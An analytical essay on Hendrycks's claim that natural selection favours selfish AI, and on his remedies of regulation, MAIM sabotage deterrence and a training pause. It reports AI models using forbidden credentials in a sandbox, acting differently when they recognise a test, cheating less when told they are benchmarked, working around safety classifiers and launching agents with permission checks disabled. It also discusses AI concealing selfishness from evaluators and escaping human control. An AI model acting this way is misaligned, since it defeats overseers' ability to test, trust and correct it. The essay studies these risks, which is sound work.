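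How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. About ten weeks passed between Anthropic's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 and its release of Mythos 5.2. At that pace, 20 generations would take nearly four years and 50 would take more than nine. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves many times an hour, which would leave people no time to find and convert anything.

### Wolves, dogs and AI

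One in eleven is a modest target, and Boudry and Friederich give reasons to think developers could meet it. They argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including a breeder's deliberate choices, but blind selection is the kind that tends to produce selfish creatures. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. A dog that attacks people usually dies or does not get to breed, so in the terms of the Price equation, breeders have made the covariance between aggression and fitness negative.

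Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this definition because developers decide which models to build and release. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated population can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that even a hostile government has no use for a weapon that turns on its maker. This is a good reply to the example about law-breaking. A company may profit from a system that deceives regulators, but it does not want to be deceived itself. It may not be able to get such a system without that risk, though, since both kinds of deception draw on the same skills.

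The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He could not see why Hendrycks was so pessimistic without offering a formal model, since biology and economics both have many. Cowen wanted a model to assume that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to assume that people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent for results when its employer cannot watch it work.

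The example can also include Cowen's point about pleasing people. If customers adopt selfish systems 15% less often than they otherwise would, the systems' fitness falls from 1.1 to 0.935, and they die out even if developers convert none of them. As before, the reduction must exceed 9.1% for this to happen. Contracts are less reassuring, because they reward results that people can observe, and Hendrycks worries about systems that only appear useful.

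Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeders in an appendix to his paper. He argued that the people who select AI systems often have only "nominal power", because they must choose whatever keeps them competitive. He regards choosing an AI for its competitiveness as natural selection, and therefore concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

The most competitive AI system need not be selfish, even though competition limits what developers can choose. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer while companies competed. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to understand than a reactor and has many more uses, and therefore many more ways to fail. But they note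 that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genetics, although potato breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes.

As with airlines, much depends on who bears the harm. If it falls on outsiders rather than customers, a developer who converts its selfish systems gives up a 10% advantage and gets nothing in return. If careful developers supply half of all AI systems and convert 15% of their selfish ones, while the others convert none, the average conversion rate is 7.5%, below the threshold. If the two halves evolve separately, nothing stops the selfish type from spreading in the careless half.

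### Systems that hide and systems that escape

Developers can convert only the systems they recognise as selfish. Hendrycks compares AI testing to the emissions tests that Volkswagen cheated with software that made its cars run cleanly only during inspections. If an AI system hides its selfishness and its successors inherit the ability to hide it, these systems can keep spreading even as developers convert the ones they detect.

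Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument may be circular, because a system would already need to be selfish to have a motive for hiding. Their objection holds for deliberate scheming, but Hendrycks's slides also describe deception that needs no motive, such as camouflage, and deception that an animal learns by trial and error. A model could likewise learn in training to hide a shortcut, because the shortcut earns a reward only when nobody notices it. Boudry and Friederich also ask why selfishness would build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it, and Hendrycks has no evidence that it would.

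They do agree with him about AI that has "gone feral", meaning systems that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing power. In their April 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. They think AI capable of true Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. Boudry, writing in Quillette (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*), thinks it is further away.

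Automated AI research would weaken the comparison with dogs even if no system escaped, because AI systems would choose which successors to build. Boudry and Friederich point out that this choice would still involve foresight, so selection would not be blind. But people benefit from domestication because breeders select for what people want, and an AI system might select for something else.

### Anthropic's sandbox tests

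Anthropic's tests in 2026 give some idea of how well a developer can remove unwanted behaviour. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Pogorelec (2026) reported the results for Help Net Security in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

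That is a 92% fall, far more than one in eleven. The comparison is loose because these figures measure how often a single model misbehaved, not how many models are selfish. Still, while competing with other companies, Anthropic greatly reduced the misbehaviour it could see without having to give up performance. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

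However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so some of the improvement might come from recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

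A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was in a benchmark. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. In an environment designed to tempt it, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A test with that label would therefore have missed about four-fifths of the cheating. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, this comparison covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, they show how a system could come to follow the rule "don't get caught" without being told to.

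Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. The model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, though the monitoring may have missed other cases.

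Hendrycks's theory does not depend on such a goal, but the behaviour must help a model spread, and none of these tests measured whether it does. A developer could check whether customers are more likely to keep using a model that takes forbidden shortcuts than one that stops and reports the obstacle.

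## What Hendrycks proposes to do about the race

Hendrycks has blamed competition since 2023, but he has changed his remedy twice. He first proposed regulation and international agreements. In 2025 he proposed that states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and in November 2026 he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs.

### Common rules and a shared project

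In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed ways to reduce what a competitor gains by cutting corners on safety. They want safety rules that bind every company, because a careful company loses much less to a hasty rival if neither may sell an untested model. They want regulators to act before a disaster, unlike in aviation, where rules are said to be "written in blood" because they follow fatal accidents. They also want regulators who do not depend on large companies for expertise, since a company with good lawyers could otherwise shape the rules to suit itself.

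Hendrycks and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed countries keep making clear that a person must always decide whether to launch. A government that believes this of its rival has less reason to automate its own response. But such assurances are hard to believe, because nobody can tell from outside how much a foreign commander relies on software. They therefore think international agreements work best with strong verification and enforcement, so that a country can hold back without fearing that others will undercut it. They also recommend using AI to defend computer networks, which requires no trust between rivals because better defences make attacks less rewarding.

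Hendrycks and his co-authors' most ambitious idea is for countries to build advanced AI together, as European states did with particle physics at CERN. Partners who share the results have no reason to race each other. But the country in the lead has the least to gain from joining, and if it stays out, the race continues between it and the project.

In the ideal world described in the 2023 proposals, developers would spend years testing each generation of AI before starting on the next. Hendrycks therefore wanted a much slower pace from the start, but the proposals included no way to make an unwilling competitor accept it.

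### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed threats as the answer to the race. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismissed a voluntary moratorium as unrealistic because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger one, such as advanced hacking, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It mentioned a "CERN for AI" only as a variant that had attracted little interest from policymakers.

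Their strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, for example by tracking advanced chips and protecting trained models from theft. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. The third part is deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

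A state mainly has to detect fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing this research at once. A country that managed it might turn a lead of a few months into overwhelming military power, or it might lose control of the result. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project even if they think its managers are competent.

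A state escalates the threat in steps. Its spies first find out what a rival is building. Saboteurs might then secretly corrupt a training run, and hackers could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. If that failed, the state could bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Under MAIM, a rival should hold back because it expects to lose its project before finishing it. In the simple model of two sides deciding whether to build superintelligence, each is tempted to race by the payoff for building while the other waits. MAIM is meant to remove that payoff. If it worked, neither side would need to trust the other's intentions.

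In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way anyway from the recommendation that they should, two claims that critics often conflate. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60% likely that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, 60% likely that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%, so a policymaker who accepted his estimates would need another plan for the other 75%.

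### What a rival can see

David Abecassis described the problem of detection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. AI takes over research one task at a time, so a country can approach the line gradually without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. Anthropic's models were already speeding up its research in 2026, and it is hard to say when that would become a recursion.

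Abecassis also found the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar criticism in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the US power grid. States could begin with spying and vague warnings, then use talks and small acts of sabotage to make the limits clearer. One weakness of the comparison is that everyone notices when the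 power goes out, whereas the first weeks of automated research might look like an ordinary increase in computing.

The two sides also disagree about how much time there would be to respond. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion could finish before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier limit if the recursion itself turned out to be too late a point to set one. Abecassis would start with the earlier limit, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. He suggests watching chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to see than research methods.

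### Whether sabotage would deter

Sabotage might only slow a project down. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a corrupted model. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI and both kept going, though he calls this a limited sample. Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

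Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easier targets than that. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its AI programme, which is partly what a rival wants.

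Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also argued that a country that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, it may as well try for dominance. Suppose dominance is worth W, holding back is worth nothing, sabotage succeeds with probability s, and a failed bid for dominance brings a loss K beyond the project itself. A bid is then worthwhile whenever (1 − s)W is greater than sK. To deter it, K must be at least a ninth of W if sabotage works 90% of the time, and at least as large as W if it works half the time. This is why Abecassis expects weak sabotage to push states toward threatening much wider attacks.

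However, holding back may still be worth something to a country, and deterrence depends on that value as much as on the threatened losses. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to aim their threats at especially risky methods, which would leave a rival free to develop AI more safely. If sabotage works 90% of the time and the permitted AI is worth at least a tenth of W, the bid is worth no more than holding back, even without further punishment.

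### Whether it would start a war

Mazarr's most serious objection is that two countries would be ready to attack each other over ambiguous evidence. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". As an invented example, suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a real bid for dominance in a given year, and spies would recognise 90% of real bids but also raise an alarm over 10% of harmless projects. Only about a third of the alarms would then be genuine. Whenever real bids are rare, even good spies will raise many false alarms.

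Hendrycks himself described this danger in 2023, when he warned that a false alarm could start a flash war. MAIM's gradual steps offer some protection, because a state that begins with covert sabotage has time to discover a mistake, but they offer less if the state believes it has only weeks to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of the race itself. They argue that states that fear superintelligence will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine, so it is better for them to discuss limits and agree on inspections first. That is a good answer if states already think this way, but Mazarr sees little sign that they do. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, promoting MAIM could cause governments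 to start fearing superintelligence.

Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind and protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These proposals directly oppose MAIM's approach to data centres. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden the centres, while Hendrycks wants rivals to be able to see and damage them.

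Whether it makes sense to harden data centres depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small, uneven steps, none of which would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, hardening is sensible. But if AI that improves itself could give one country a decisive lead within months, hardening a data centre would frighten a rival into attacking early.

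### Competing without racing

The competitiveness part of the strategy is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's own warnings. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, he and his colleagues advise countries to strengthen their armed forces with AI, secure their supplies of drones, and make more chips at home. But they also write that "superiority is not synonymous with security". This follows from the 2023 argument, in which a country that gains an advantage through automation frightens its rival into automating too.

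Some of this advice is compatible with the warning. A country with its own chip factories is less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, where companies make most of the best AI chips, and building those factories threatens nobody. Building drones is harder to reconcile with the warning, because a rival has to respond to them. Mazarr interprets competitiveness even more aggressively, as making sure that others do not reach superintelligence first. That would conflict with deterrence, which is supposed to stop anyone from trying to reach it.

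Read charitably, Hendrycks wants competition up to a limit and sabotage beyond it. But several of the dangers he described in 2023 can arise below that limit. Officers could still run out of time to check an AI system's recommendations, and companies could still hand over one decision after another to AI. MAIM addresses the race to superintelligence, so other policies would have to address these slower losses of control.

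### A motive without a rival

In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks names a cause of danger other than competition. He blames utilitarians at AI companies who "imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. If AI systems can be happy, a utilitarian may count their happiness equally with people's, and might accept a future in which AIs replace humans.

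This motive differs from the one in the 10% example, where a general risks extinction only to avoid defeat. Someone content for AI to replace humanity has less to fear from extinction and might take the same risk even without a rival. Proof that every competitor had stopped would therefore make no difference to this person, although it would reassure the general. A joint project like CERN would end the race but might still hire people with this motive.

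Utilitarianism does not by itself recommend haste. If a happy future could last a billion years, waiting ten years loses only one part in 100 million of it. The delay would be justified even if it reduced the risk of ruining that future by much less than most safety researchers hope. A utilitarian who wants to rush must therefore believe that waiting adds almost no safety, or have some other reason, which could be competition. The importance of the new cause also depends on who holds these views, because a chief executive who welcomed humanity's replacement would be far more dangerous than a junior researcher who did.

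### The call for a pause

Hendrycks made his call for a pause at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, on 18 November 2026. According to Constantin, he wanted to stop the biggest training runs indefinitely, with exceptions for voice models and for narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and could use the time to make them more reliable, remove hidden weaknesses and help repair vulnerable infrastructure.

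Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". OpenAI's lobbying against mandatory outside audits supports part of this complaint. But companies that can defeat a modest rule will fight a drastic one harder. Hendrycks answered that voters had given a drastic rule a better chance. He said the November midterm elections had shown how strongly they felt about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly.

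A pause would treat competitors alike, as the regulations he proposed in 2023 would have done. No company would lose its place by stopping, and all would keep some income. That makes a pause very different from one company's decision to wait. Later that month, for example, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying its next model's initial training until at least January. Hendrycks also played down what patients would lose, saying that the leading companies other than Google put few people on healthcare, in some cases one or none, because they earn their money from coding.

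Hendrycks was describing American politics, and his 2025 objection that rivals might carry on still applies to a pause in one country. He and Khoja had written that wary states would probably reject a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. A US law could bind American companies, but a pause that included China would need inspections and perhaps the threat of sabotage, in which case MAIM would be a way to enforce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed something similar in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

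Michael Barbaro, who moderated the panel, said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Hendrycks had become an adviser to xAI in 2023. Leaving such posts removed an obvious conflict of interest, since he was asking the government to stop such companies' main work, but it also ended whatever influence he had from inside.

### Enforcing a pause

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for the largest training runs, which need enormous buildings, a lot of electricity and specialised chips that few factories can make. A government can inspect those without reading anyone's messages.

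Several people have published similar proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current AI. Felix Choussat, writing in the magazine Hendrycks edits, argues that the United States and China could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would be intrusive for the companies' employees, but most people would never notice.

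Hendrycks's exceptions make the inspectors' job harder. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, so a company that still sells access to its models keeps most of the equipment it would need to cheat. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them. Companies can also improve a finished model considerably with further training and better software around it, as Abecassis pointed out in his criticism of MAIM. A limit on the biggest training runs wouldn't prevent this unless the rules also covered such improvements.

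Hodak's objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years and about 100 in ten. A government could watch every site with 100,000 chips fairly easily. Watching every site with 100 would mean inspecting universities and ordinary businesses, and the alternative is to restrict the research that reduces the computing needed. An indefinite pause therefore needs either a way to end once the models are safe enough or an ever wider search for people who might break it.
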